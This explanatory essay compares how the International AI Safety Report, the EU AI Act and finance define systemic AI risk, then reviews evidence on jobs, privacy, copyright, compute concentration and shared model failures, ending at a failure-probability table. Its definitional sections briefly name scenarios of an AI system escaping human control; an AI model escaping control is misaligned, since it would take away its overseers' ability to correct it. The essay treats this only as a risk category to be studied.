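# Systemic risks from general-purpose AI in the International AI Safety Report

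## What the report means by systemic risk

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring review of the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Examples include the large language models behind chatbots and agents. The report covers what these systems can do, what risks they pose and how those risks can be managed. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. The project began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, where the governments present agreed to support a shared scientific assessment.

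Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), the interim report, came out in May for a summit in Seoul. Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the first full edition, followed in January, shortly before a summit in Paris. The second full edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), came out in February for a summit in India. The number of contributing experts grew from 75 to 96 to more than 100. Some 30 countries, the EU, the UN and (from 2025) the OECD nominated members of an advisory panel. The British government started the process, and its AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) helps run the secretariat, but the experts had full discretion over the content. They summarise evidence and recommend no policies, so their calling something a systemic risk creates no duty to act on it, although the same term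 does create duties in EU law.

All three editions sort risks into three groups. Malicious use covers deliberate harm: fake content aimed at individuals, manipulation of public opinion, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical attacks. Malfunctions cover harm that no user intended: unreliable output, bias, and loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control with no clear way back. The third group is systemic risks, and the 2025 report has six of them:

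- Labour markets: automation could cost many people their current jobs, though new jobs may offset some or all of the loss.
- The AI research divide: a few Western countries and China do most of the research and development, and other countries may come to depend on them.
- Market concentration and single points of failure: a few companies dominate, so one bug could disrupt many organisations at once.
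- The environment: building and running AI uses growing amounts of energy, water and raw materials.
- Privacy: models can leak personal information, and people can use them to infer it.
- Copyright: developers train models on creative work, often under unsettled law about consent and payment.

A 2023 policy brief by Pegah Maham and Sabrina Küspert had already divided the risks of general-purpose AI into three categories: unreliability, misuse and systemic risks.

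### Three definitions

A note at the start of the 2025 report's section on systemic risks defines them as "broader societal risks associated with AI deployment, beyond the capabilities of individual models". The definition comes from *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* (2024), a call for grant applications from the AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. The institute's work had included testing models for dangerous capabilities. It used the phrase "beyond the capabilities of individual models" to tell applicants that the new programme would also cover what happens when schools, hospitals and banks adopt AI, how AI agents might interact with one another, and how well critical infrastructure would withstand AI-assisted cyberattacks.

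That wording is sensible for announcing a research programme, but it is much harder to use as a test of which harms are systemic, and it fits the report's six categories poorly. The institute named labour markets among its topics but did not mention copyright, privacy or the environment. It also treated the exposure of infrastructure to cyberattack as systemic, whereas the 2025 report puts cyberattacks under malicious use.

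The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law, defines systemic risk in almost the opposite way. Article 3, in the European Commission's online text, describes it as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed what the most advanced models have shown. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, the line of firms that build on a model and sell products made with it.

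Article 51 sets out which models fall under the systemic risk rules. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps. The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact it judges equivalent. Recital 111, in the Act's explanatory preamble, calls for the threshold to change as algorithms and hardware improve. The provider of a model that crosses the threshold must look for systemic harms, but crossing it does not make any particular harm systemic.

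The note in the 2025 report warns readers that the EU uses the term differently. But it describes the EU usage as a label for models with a high impact on society, judged by criteria such as training compute and number of users. This combines two separate steps in the EU AI Act, where Article 3 defines systemic risk and Article 51 sets the rules for classifying models. The important difference is in the definition, because the EU makes frontier capability a condition of systemic risk and the 2025 report does not.

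In finance, the term has an older meaning, which is the risk that linked failures bring down a whole system, as when one bank's collapse spreads to others. A loss must spread through the links between firms to be systemic in this sense, so a modest loss can qualify when a huge but contained one does not. The AI Act comes closest to this idea at the end of Recital 110, which lists the risk of a chain reaction that could affect an entire city, field of activity or community.

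### Five test cases

The three definitions give different results for ordinary examples. The table shows the results of applying each definition's wording to five cases. These are interpretations of the texts, not rulings by a court or regulator.

| Case | 2025 report | EU AI Act | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model fails and many banks halt | Yes | Only if the failure is specific to frontier capabilities | Yes |
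| Firms hire fewer junior staff | Yes | Doubtful | No |
| Someone designs a pathogen with AI help | No, malicious use | Yes | Not in itself |
| A developer copies books for training | On the list, but outside the wording | No | No |
| An AI system escapes human control | No, malfunction | Yes | Not in itself |

The bank case comes closest to meeting all the definitions. The banks' failures are not independent because they share a model, and the 2025 report gives nearly the same example, with finance and healthcare as the exposed sectors. Recital 110 of the EU rules includes disruptions of critical sectors, but the risk must still be specific to high-impact capabilities. If a routine software fault took the model offline, an older, weaker model with the same customers would have caused the same damage, so the risk comes from how many banks use the model rather than from its capabilities. The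 EU test would more plausibly cover an autonomous agent that makes bad trades no earlier model could have made.

Under the report's usage, a fall in junior hiring is clearly a systemic risk, since the report lists labour markets first among such risks. It would not count as one in finance, because a slow change in hiring involves no spreading failure. Under EU law, one could argue that it threatens economic security, which Recital 110 also names. The difficulty is again that the risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, and this one is not if firms can cut junior posts using cheap models well behind the frontier. As the frontier advances, a harm that many models can cause may therefore fall outside the EU definition without becoming any less harmful.

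The classifications are reversed for the pathogen. It is close to the standard example of a systemic risk in the EU sense, since the worry is that the most capable models give people abilities they would otherwise lack. The 2025 report classifies the same event as malicious use, because someone chose to do it. An epidemic could later overwhelm hospitals and supply chains, and that cascade would interest someone who studies financial crises, but designing the pathogen is not itself a linked failure.

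The report includes copying books as one of its categories, but its definition of systemic risk does not cover it, because the developer copies the books before deploying anything. EU law regulates copying separately from systemic risk. The law firm AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that copyright duties apply to all providers of general-purpose models, while safety duties apply only to providers of models with systemic risk.

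The EU classifies loss of control as a systemic risk, while the report classifies it as a malfunction. The report's category does not fit neatly with what its 2025 edition calls "passive" scenarios, in which AI systems do not actively undermine human control. If people lose control by gradually handing decisions to systems that work as intended, nothing has malfunctioned, and the process looks much like the other effects of widespread deployment.

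### How the EU applies its definition

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary means of complying with the EU AI Act, sets out what the EU definition of systemic risk requires of providers. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. According to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers that follow the code's safety chapter must always assess four "specified" risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

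None of the four risks on the EU's compulsory list belongs to the report's systemic group. The report puts weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation under malicious use, and loss of control under malfunctions. The word "systemic" therefore covers different risks in the two documents.

The six categories still have some place in EU law. The Future of Life Institute's online copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter* includes a second step in which providers look for further risks, with examples that include privacy, the environment, economic security and concentration of power. But the chapter sets out three essential characteristics of a systemic risk, and the first is that the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. Cascading effects and irreversibility count only as contributing characteristics. Providers could therefore consider a data centre's water use in the second step and still find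 that it doesn't qualify as a systemic risk.

The chairs who led the drafting of the chapter read the definition narrowly as well. In their opening statement, they call specificity to frontier capabilities its core component and say they wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers. They also warn that hundreds of models may cross the 10^25 threshold within a few years, so the presumption would no longer single out the most advanced ones. Researchers outside government have not settled on one usage either. The expert survey *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), led by Risto Uuk, covers nuclear and biological threats, which would fall under a different category in the report.

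### Whether the definition fits the list

The word "deployment" is too narrow for other risks on the list as well as copyright. Developers use electricity and water to train a model before anyone can use it, and the 2025 report attributes the environmental burden to development and deployment together. The AI research divide concerns who can build models. The interim report's executive summary used a better phrase, tracing systemic risks to "widespread development and adoption" of the technology, which covers all of these. The 2025 report kept the list but described it more narrowly.

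The phrase "beyond the capabilities of individual models" at first seems just as problematic. According to the labour section of the 2025 report, the effect on wages and employment depends on how quickly capabilities improve, how widely businesses adopt the systems, and how demand for human labour responds. The size of the impact depends "in large part" on the first of these. If the definition excludes any risk that depends on what models can do, it excludes labour market risks, the first category on the list.

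The executive summary supports a more charitable reading. It describes systemic risks as going beyond the risks "directly posed by capabilities of individual models". On this reading, a risk can depend heavily on capability and still be systemic, provided the harm also requires something else, such as thousands of firms deciding to adopt AI. Labour market risks easily meet that condition. My objection is therefore only that the quoted definition leaves out the useful word "directly".

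Privacy violations and shared failures are harder to justify as systemic risks. A chatbot that repeats a patient's medical details has malfunctioned, and a person who uses AI to work out a stranger's address is misusing it. Neither case requires a society-wide effect. The interim report's highlights mention privacy violations alongside scams and biased decisions as examples of harm from malfunctioning or maliciously used AI. A bug that stops many hospitals at once is also a malfunction, though it harms more people.

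The best reply is that the report places harms in the third group by where they appear, and in the other two by how they start. Job losses appear in the labour market, dependence appears between countries, and emissions appear in the atmosphere. On this view, it does not matter that a developer copies books before release, because the effect falls on creative professions as a whole. This defence is a reconstruction and is not quoted from any edition. It explains most of the list, but a grouping that uses two principles at once will have overlaps. For example, manipulation of public opinion clearly appears in society, yet the report lists it under malicious use.

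Readers therefore learn little about a harm from the label "systemic". A risk in this group need not be large, spread from one organisation to another or be hard to reverse, so each of the six risks needs its own evidence.

### From six headings to two

The interim report used nearly the same six headings as the 2025 report but did not define systemic risks. After them came a section on cross-cutting risk factors, which are features of AI or its surroundings that make several risks worse. The technical factors Bengio listed were the difficulty of making systems behave as intended, poor understanding of their inner workings, and the development of autonomous agents. The societal factors were slow regulation and competitive pressure to release products quickly. The 2025 report moved much of this material to a chapter on risk management and put a section on models that anyone can download in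 its place. It also added the definition and gave more prominence to evidence gaps and the challenges that policymakers face.

Bengio and colleagues made a far larger change in the 2026 report. They kept labour markets, added risks to human autonomy, and included nothing else in the systemic group. Their general reason was that, after consultation, they had narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, because careful analysis is most useful where uncertainty is high. They also wanted to complement other work on broader concerns, including that of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. A footnote lists bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as subjects that were covered in the 2025 report but fall outside the narrower scope.

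The footnote does not mention the AI research divide or market concentration, and the 2026 report's account of its scope does not explain why either heading was dropped. Some of the old material still appears elsewhere. The risk management chapter now treats single points of failure as a problem of institutional design and coordination. In the same chapter, Bengio and colleagues observe that developers who keep their training data secret may be concealing the use of copyrighted work. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister who wrote one of the forewords, lists concentration of power among the edition's subjects, though no section has that title.

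The 2026 report also changed the definition of systemic risks, which now result from "widespread deployment of highly capable general-purpose AI" across society and the economy. This removes the puzzle about capabilities, and both remaining headings concern deployment. It also brings the report slightly closer to the EU's usage, since frontier capability now helps determine what the report covers. The two usages still differ because the report does not class weapons or loss of control as systemic risks.

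Human autonomy, the new heading, concerns people's ability to make informed choices and act on them. Bengio and colleagues cite early evidence that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking. It can also encourage automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output without checking it enough. Another concern is AI companions, apps that offer conversation and something like friendship. Tens of millions of people use them, and a small minority show growing loneliness and social withdrawal. The apps may not be the cause, since lonely people may be more likely to seek them out. It is also not obvious that autonomy belongs at the frontier of capabilities. People can rely too heavily on a mediocre chatbot, and the energy needed to train the largest models, which the new scope excludes, is at least as much a frontier problem.

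## Effects on jobs, privacy and creative work

The risk to labour markets has by far the most new evidence of the six systemic risks in the 2025 report. The report traces the effect on jobs and wages to AI capability, adoption and demand for labour.

### What determines the effect on jobs

AI's capabilities limit which tasks it can take over. In early 2025, general-purpose AI could do many kinds of office work, but people often had to check the results. Agents that complete long chains of tasks unaided could replace whole workflows, so the report expects them to disrupt jobs more than chatbots do.

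Firms' use of AI lags behind what it can do because they need profitable uses for it and often have to reorganise around it. One estimate in the 2025 report is that automation would save businesses money on only 23% of the visual tasks that AI could automate. In a US survey, 27% of firms using AI had replaced some workers' tasks with it, but only 5% reported any change in headcount, and more than half of those changes were increases.

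Demand is the least intuitive of the three. Suppose AI raises output per hour by 25% in some trade and prices fall in step, to 1/1.25, or 80%, of their old level. The elasticity of demand, e, determines how much more customers then buy. It is roughly the percentage rise in sales for each 1% fall in price. If e is constant, sales grow by a factor of 1.25^e. Each hour now produces 1.25 times as much, so hours worked change by a factor of 1.25^e / 1.25, or 1.25^(e-1).

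| Elasticity (e) | Change in output | Change in hours worked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +12% | −11% |
| 1 | +25% | none |
| 1.5 | +40% | +12% |

The same technology can therefore shrink one trade and expand another. Few people would buy more tax returns if the price fell, but many new customers might buy cheaper software. If firms kept their old prices, customers would buy no more than before and hours worked would fall by 20%. The example leaves out the rest of the economy, where customers spend what they save, and treats all workers as interchangeable. The second simplification matters a great deal because the clearest changes so far are among young workers.

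### The evidence in the 2025 report

The most quoted figures in the 2025 report come from researchers at the International Monetary Fund, who compared the abilities that occupations need with what AI can do. They estimated that AI could affect 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones. These figures measure exposure, meaning the share of a job's tasks that AI could help with or take over, not expected job losses.

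On productivity, the report cites Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond's *Generative AI at Work* (2023). The study covered about 5,000 customer service agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages, so agents still waiting for it served as a comparison group. The assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 14% on average, and the least experienced agents gained most. This is good evidence about output per agent, but it can't be used to predict how many agents the company will want, which depends on demand.

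The report's most direct evidence of harm was a study by Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou of an online freelance platform. They compared writers with freelancers in less affected lines of work, before and after the release of ChatGPT. Four months after the release, the number of writing jobs posted had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. Clients can stop hiring freelancers immediately, so effects should appear early on such a platform, but they are a poor guide to what happens to salaried staff.

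The 2025 report cites a paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, for the claim that AI had greatly raised productivity in scientific discovery. The paper described a company where researchers with an AI tool produced 44% more new materials, according to The Decoder's *MIT says a high profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted*. MIT disowned the paper in May 2025, after the report was published. In MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record*, the economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor state that they have "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". The report used the paper only to suggest that general-purpose AI might speed up research further, so its main conclusions about jobs do not depend on it.

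### Young workers in exposed jobs

By the time of the 2026 report, economists had payroll records from the first years after ChatGPT's release. Bengio and colleagues cite national studies from the US and Denmark that found no link between AI and total employment. Other studies found that in the jobs most exposed to AI, employment fell among early-career workers but held steady or rose among older workers. On freelance platforms, demand for writing and translation fell sharply, while demand for machine learning programming rose by 24%.

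The best-known payroll study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), has since been extended to June 2026. It uses records from the payroll company ADP to track 3.5 to 5 million US workers a month, and divides occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10% in the other three. The study's headline figure is that employment of young workers in exposed jobs is 19% lower than it would be had it kept pace with employment of young workers in the other jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Roughly half of that gap comes from growth in the other jobs. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew about 6%.

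Employers did this mainly by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them. The distinction affects how much harm to expect. The 2025 report cites research in which people who lost their jobs earned 5–30% less for as long as 20 years and had a 50–100% higher risk of death in the first year. Graduates who never get a first job in the field may also be badly off, but these studies did not measure that.

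Hiring fell among novices even though AI assistants help novices most. Bengio and colleagues cite research that offers an explanation. When AI automates a job's simpler tasks, which usually go to beginners, the remaining tasks require more skill, so wages rise but fewer people qualify. If AI automates the expert tasks instead, more people can do the job and pay falls.

It is much less certain that AI caused the gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find the declines mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them. The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they exclude technology firms. Their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), gives reasons for caution: the gap shrinks once they account for education, some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and national surveys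 show smaller differences than ADP's records. In *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, Atkinson and Yamco (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, also find a correlation with exposure only among younger workers, and infer only a slight effect on total unemployment.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

The main contrary evidence comes from Denmark. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared people who used chatbots at work with similar people who did not, before and after the tools arrived. Two years after ChatGPT's release, the differences in earnings and hours were close to zero, and the estimates rule out average effects above 2%. The same was true of people who used chatbots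 every day.

These findings conflict less than they appear to, because Humlum and Vestergaard also find falling employment among young Danes in exposed occupations. They do not find a larger fall at workplaces that adopted chatbots. The American study compares occupations with one another, whereas the Danish one compares adopters with non-adopters in the same occupations. Accountancy firms might all cut junior hiring by a tenth, some because a chatbot does the work and others because they expect to buy one soon or are losing clients to firms that have one. The American comparison would then show the whole fall, but the Danish one would show no difference because adopters and non-adopters had made the same cut.

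But the same pattern would appear if a general slump unrelated to AI had hit junior accountants everywhere. The Danish result is evidence against the simplest explanation, that each firm replaces its own juniors with a chatbot, but it doesn't show what caused the fall.

The timing of the data may also matter, since the Danish records ended in December 2024. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a study by economists at Denmark's central bank, followed firms for about another year and did find a difference. By late 2025, employment at firms that first used AI in 2023 was 11% below its earlier path, relative to firms that did not use AI. The whole shortfall came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent staff, which hired less, particularly for jobs exposed to AI. These firms employ too few people to affect national employment.

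I would not rely too heavily on the 11% figure, because Bonin and colleagues calculate each firm's path from its growth in 2021 and 2022, and firms that grew unusually fast in those years might have slowed anyway. They do not claim to have shown that AI caused the difference.

Elsewhere in the Nordic countries the results are mixed. *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?* (Hernæs and Kostøl, 2026) examines private-sector employment in Norway up to February 2026. It finds some decline among young software developers, but no clear gap for young workers across all the most exposed occupations, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate fall. It also describes a Swedish study in which employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs fell by 5.5%, a drop the study attributes partly to higher interest rates.

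*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) finds no significant rise in unemployment among recent US graduates in the summer of 2026. This is compatible with fewer junior posts in exposed occupations, because a graduate who hoped to write software but took a job in a shop counts as employed. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (Chen, Kane and colleagues, 2025) finds that earnings rose in highly exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release. Such a rise could come partly from firms hiring fewer juniors, which increases average pay even if nobody gets a raise.

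### Modest effects or a collapse in wages

None of these studies can settle the larger dispute, which is about AI that does far more work than current payroll data reflect. The interim report described claims of extreme falls in labour demand as "relatively fringe" among economists. The 2025 report called such claims "controversial", and the 2026 report presents them as one side of a disagreement. The reports have come to treat the view more seriously, but the first two cite no survey of economists to support their descriptions, so the new wording is weak evidence that economists changed their minds.

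Acemoglu makes the best case for modest effects in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He reasons that AI can raise productivity only by the share of work it changes multiplied by the saving on that work. He estimates that AI could affect about 20% of tasks and that firms would find it worthwhile for about 23% of those within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. A saving of about 14% on those tasks raises total productivity by less than 0.7% over the decade. The record of past automation also supports his view, since it raised average wages in the long run without lasting job losses. More than 60% of employment in 2018 was in jobs whose titles did not exist in 1940.

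The inputs to Acemoglu's estimate are a weakness, because the exposure figures describe what language models could do in early 2023 and the 23% comes from the study of visual tasks mentioned above. Better models would raise both numbers, and therefore his estimate.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, assumes the opposite, that machines may eventually do every task. As long as some tasks still need people, automating the rest makes human work scarcer and more valuable, so wages can rise. Once machines can do everything, no employer has reason to pay a person more than the machine costs, and that cost falls as compute gets cheaper. New kinds of work wouldn't prevent this, because machines could do them too. Wages could grow for years and then collapse, with the income going to whoever owns the machines.

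This argument is hard to fault if AI will do nearly all work more cheaply than people, including work that nobody has invented yet, except for jobs in which customers insist on a human. The main dispute is whether that premise holds. Both sides would predict healthy wages today, so current wages don't settle it.

Short-term forecasts are easier to check. Humlum and Vestergaard cite a 2025 forecast by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. There is no sign of job losses on that scale in American payroll data up to June 2026, although the forecast period runs until 2030.

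### Three ways to lose privacy

The 2025 report separates privacy risks by how the information leaks. One way is that models memorise some of their training text, and users can sometimes get them to reproduce it. This can affect people who have never used AI, since a friend's public post can put their details in the training data.

Information can also leak while people use a system. An AI medical assistant might fetch a patient's records and add them to the model's instructions, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. If the assistant then searches the web, its search terms could reveal the patient's illness to an outside company. Cleaning the training data would not prevent this, because the records were never in it.

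People can also use AI to violate privacy without any leak, by working out who someone is, or what they would rather keep private, from scraps of public information. Removing names is often not enough, because the surrounding details identify the person.

In *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Simon Lermen and colleagues used language models to match anonymous profiles that belonged to the same person, for example on the forum Hacker News and LinkedIn. In their best result, the models found 68% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches they proposed were correct. The best older method found almost none of the true matches. The models would probably find fewer matches among careful users, because some of the test subjects had publicly linked their own accounts, and such people may reveal more about themselves than most.

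According to the 2025 report, no major AI vendor had reported a high-profile leak of user or commercial information. This overlooks a bug that OpenAI disclosed in March 2023, which had shown some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. The lack of reports is even weaker evidence that strangers aren't identifying people from their old posts, because those people may never find out.

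### Copyright in training and in outputs

Copyright disputes arise because developers copy works to train models, and because the trained models may reproduce protected passages for users. Either act can be unlawful without the other. The US allows some unlicensed copying as "fair use", while the EU has an exception for text and data mining, from which rights holders can usually opt out.

In 2025, US courts began to rule on whether training AI on copyrighted work is fair use. In February, a federal court in Delaware decided that Ross Intelligence's copying of Thomson Reuters material to build a competing legal research tool was not fair use. The tool was not generative AI. In June, two judges in California sided largely with developers. The judge in *Bartz v. Anthropic* held that training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to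 pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, and the judge gave preliminary approval in September. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the writers who sued lost because they had too little evidence of harm to their sales. The judge added that training without permission would be illegal in many cases, since AI could flood the market with competing works. Neither California case was decided on whether the models' outputs infringed copyright.

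European courts have focused more on what a model contains. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA, a German music rights society, against OpenAI. It found that the company's models had memorised song lyrics, that this counted as copying, and that the outputs also infringed. It held that the text and data mining exception did not protect OpenAI. A month later, a Hamburg appeals court applied the exception to the copying of a photograph for a training dataset. The two rulings are compatible if the exception covers analysing a work but not storing it in the model.

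In Britain, the High Court ruled in November 2025 that Stability AI's image generator was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs, because the model did not store them. Getty had dropped its claim about training for lack of evidence that the training took place in the UK, so the judgment did not decide whether training there would be lawful. The London and Munich courts gave different answers about whether a model contains copies, but the facts of the cases differed, and higher courts can revise both rulings.

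This uncertainty also affects safety research. The 2025 report argues that fear of lawsuits discourages developers from disclosing their training data, which makes it harder for outsiders to study how likely a model is to reveal private information or show bias. Developers do have reason to worry, since rights holders can use a list of sources to work out whom to sue. The Anthropic settlement strengthens the argument, because the costly issue in that case was where the books came from. But developers also want to hide their methods from competitors, so clearer law alone might not make them more open. The EU's AI Act addresses disclosure directly by requiring providers to publish a summary of their training content.

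Much of the risk to creative work would remain even if either side won a complete legal victory over training data. Copywriters can still lose clients to a model trained entirely on licensed text, and newspapers can still lose readers to lawful summaries of the news. Many websites have responded by blocking the programs that collect training data. These blocks can also shut out archives and academic researchers, while the largest AI companies can afford to buy licences.

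## Concentrated development, shared failures and environmental costs

Large companies can more easily afford licences, but their access to compute is a bigger advantage. Compute means the chips, software and data centres used to train and run AI, or the amount of calculation they perform. Leading models need more compute every year, which shuts most countries out of the research, favours companies with a great deal of capital, and uses growing amounts of electricity and water.

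According to the 2025 report, the cost of training a leading model had risen 2–3 times a year for eight years and could pass $1 billion by 2027. The trend suggests this could happen sooner. Google's Gemini Ultra cost an estimated $191 million to train in 2023, and if that cost only doubled each year, it would pass $1 billion in 2026. Several leading developers no longer publish the details outsiders need to make such estimates, so the supply of chips has become a better guide. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. By the end of 2025 it equalled about 17.1 million H100s, the Nvidia chip used as the common unit.

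### The AI research divide

According to the 2025 report, the US produced 56% of notable models in 2023. The research group Epoch AI keeps the list of notable models, which it selects for technical advances, historical importance or citations. Using the same list, Stanford HAI counted about 95 models in 2025, including 50 from the US, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. Canada, France, Hong Kong and the UK had one each. The US share has barely changed since 2023, and the US and China together account for more than four-fifths of the 2025 models. Companies working alone produced 87 of the models, and universities working alone produced one.

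Researchers elsewhere usually start from a model that someone else trained. It may handle their languages badly because little of its training text was in those languages. They often need a partner abroad to get computing time or to publish in the leading venues, and many of the best researchers leave. The US has long been the main destination, but that may be changing. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* reports that the number of AI scholars moving there has fallen 89% since 2017. India had the largest net outflow of the 21 countries in Stanford's data for 2025, but the loss was tiny compared with its pool of about 50,000 AI authors and inventors. Even a small outflow can do harm if the people who leave would have taught the next generation.

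Companies outsource the collection, cleaning and labelling of training data to contract workers in poorer countries. The 2025 report calls this "ghost work" because users of the finished product rarely know about it. The work brings in income, but the workers have few protections, and the platforms leave when they find cheaper labour elsewhere. Some workers have to look at graphic material, which can cause post-traumatic stress.

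The 2025 report concluded that attempts to close the divide had not succeeded, and it found little evidence about what might. Technology companies had paid for digital skills courses across Africa, Latin America and Asia, but there was no evidence that the courses led to significant new models. New data centres might stand idle for lack of experts. These may be a single problem, since trained people leave if they have no computing power to work with, and data centres can't be used without such people. If so, a study of either remedy alone would find little effect. Producing a significant model is also a very demanding measure of success. Most countries would benefit much sooner from being able to adapt and run existing models. Many still make little use of them, and Bengio and colleagues put adoption below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

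### What Chinese open models change

The best argument that the divide is narrowing comes from Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) name GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 as the latest in a series of striking releases. As of March 2026, the top American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% in Stanford HAI's comparison.

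Open weights are free to download, which by a rough calculation reduces the cost of entry several hundredfold. Training a leading model can take 10,000 H100 chips, or $200–300 million at the $20,000–30,000 per chip that the 2025 report gives for late 2024. Running a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, requires at least 13 of them, because the model takes up 1,000 gigabytes and each chip holds 80. Those 13 chips cost $260,000–390,000 before servers and electricity, which a ministry or a group of universities could afford.

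In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the computing capacity of a site in Inner Mongolia that is probably among China's largest AI data centres. They counted the cooling units in satellite images, worked out how much heat the units could remove, and inferred how much power the computers could draw. Combining this with Huawei's chip sales, they estimated that the site had the equivalent of 81,000 H100 chips in operation, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

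One site cannot represent a whole country, but broader figures are consistent with this example. Everlyn and colleagues estimate that China has over 24 gigawatts of data centre capacity of all kinds, compared with 56 in the US. The gap in chips is much wider. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia, largely because US export controls limit its access to advanced manufacturing. According to a longer analysis by Epoch AI, the supply of fast memory is currently the main constraint, but by 2028 the constraint starts to shift towards the weaker performance of each chip.

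Chinese developers have evidently come close to the frontier with far less hardware, so a shortage of compute does not rule out good models. For a third country, though, the benefit is mostly a wider choice of suppliers. The country can keep any model it has downloaded, but it still depends on a foreign company for the next version and on foreign chips to run the model.

### Why a few companies lead

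High entry costs keep newcomers out of AI, and economies of scale favour companies that are already large. If a model costs $1 billion to develop, a company with 100 million customers must recover $10 from each, while one with 10 million must recover $100. The 2025 report also describes a feedback effect in which more users generate more data, which improves the next model and so attracts more users.

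The feedback effect is the weakest part of this account, because it implies that an early leader should stay ahead. The investment firm Menlo Ventures, in *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, estimated that OpenAI's share of business spending on access to language models fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40%. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so its figures deserve some caution, but a reversal on that scale is hard to reconcile with a decisive advantage from user data. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together still had 88% of the spending, so the market was as concentrated as the 2025 report claimed.

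The 2025 report based its claim that concentration had persisted through 2024 partly on three companies' 67% share of cloud computing, but many customers rent cloud computers for purposes other than AI. The 2026 edition of the AI Index gives a more detailed picture, in which concentration increases from model development to chip supply to chip manufacturing. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba released 42 of the roughly 95 notable models of 2025. Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI compute. One Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes virtually every leading AI chip, including Nvidia's.

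US competition authorities measure market concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding up the results. They call a market highly concentrated if the total exceeds 1,800. A 60% share contributes 3,600 by itself. The measure normally uses sales, whereas these figures cover chips already in use, but 3,600 is twice the threshold.

If governments fund smaller rivals, the large companies may end up buying them. Concentration also gives a few executives unusual influence over what AI systems will say and who may use them, which would be a concern even if the systems never broke down.

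### When many users fail at once

A single point of failure is a part whose failure disrupts the whole system. Market concentration makes such parts more likely, but a dominant company can run separate systems that rarely fail together, and several small companies can all depend on the same supplier.

Suppose ten firms each face a 1% chance that their AI model fails on a given day. They could all use the same model, or ten models that fail independently.

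| | One shared model | Ten independent models |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of firms that fail | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one fails | 1% | 9.6% |
| Chance that at least two fail | 1% | 0.4% |
| Chance that all ten fail | 1% | 1 in 10^20 |

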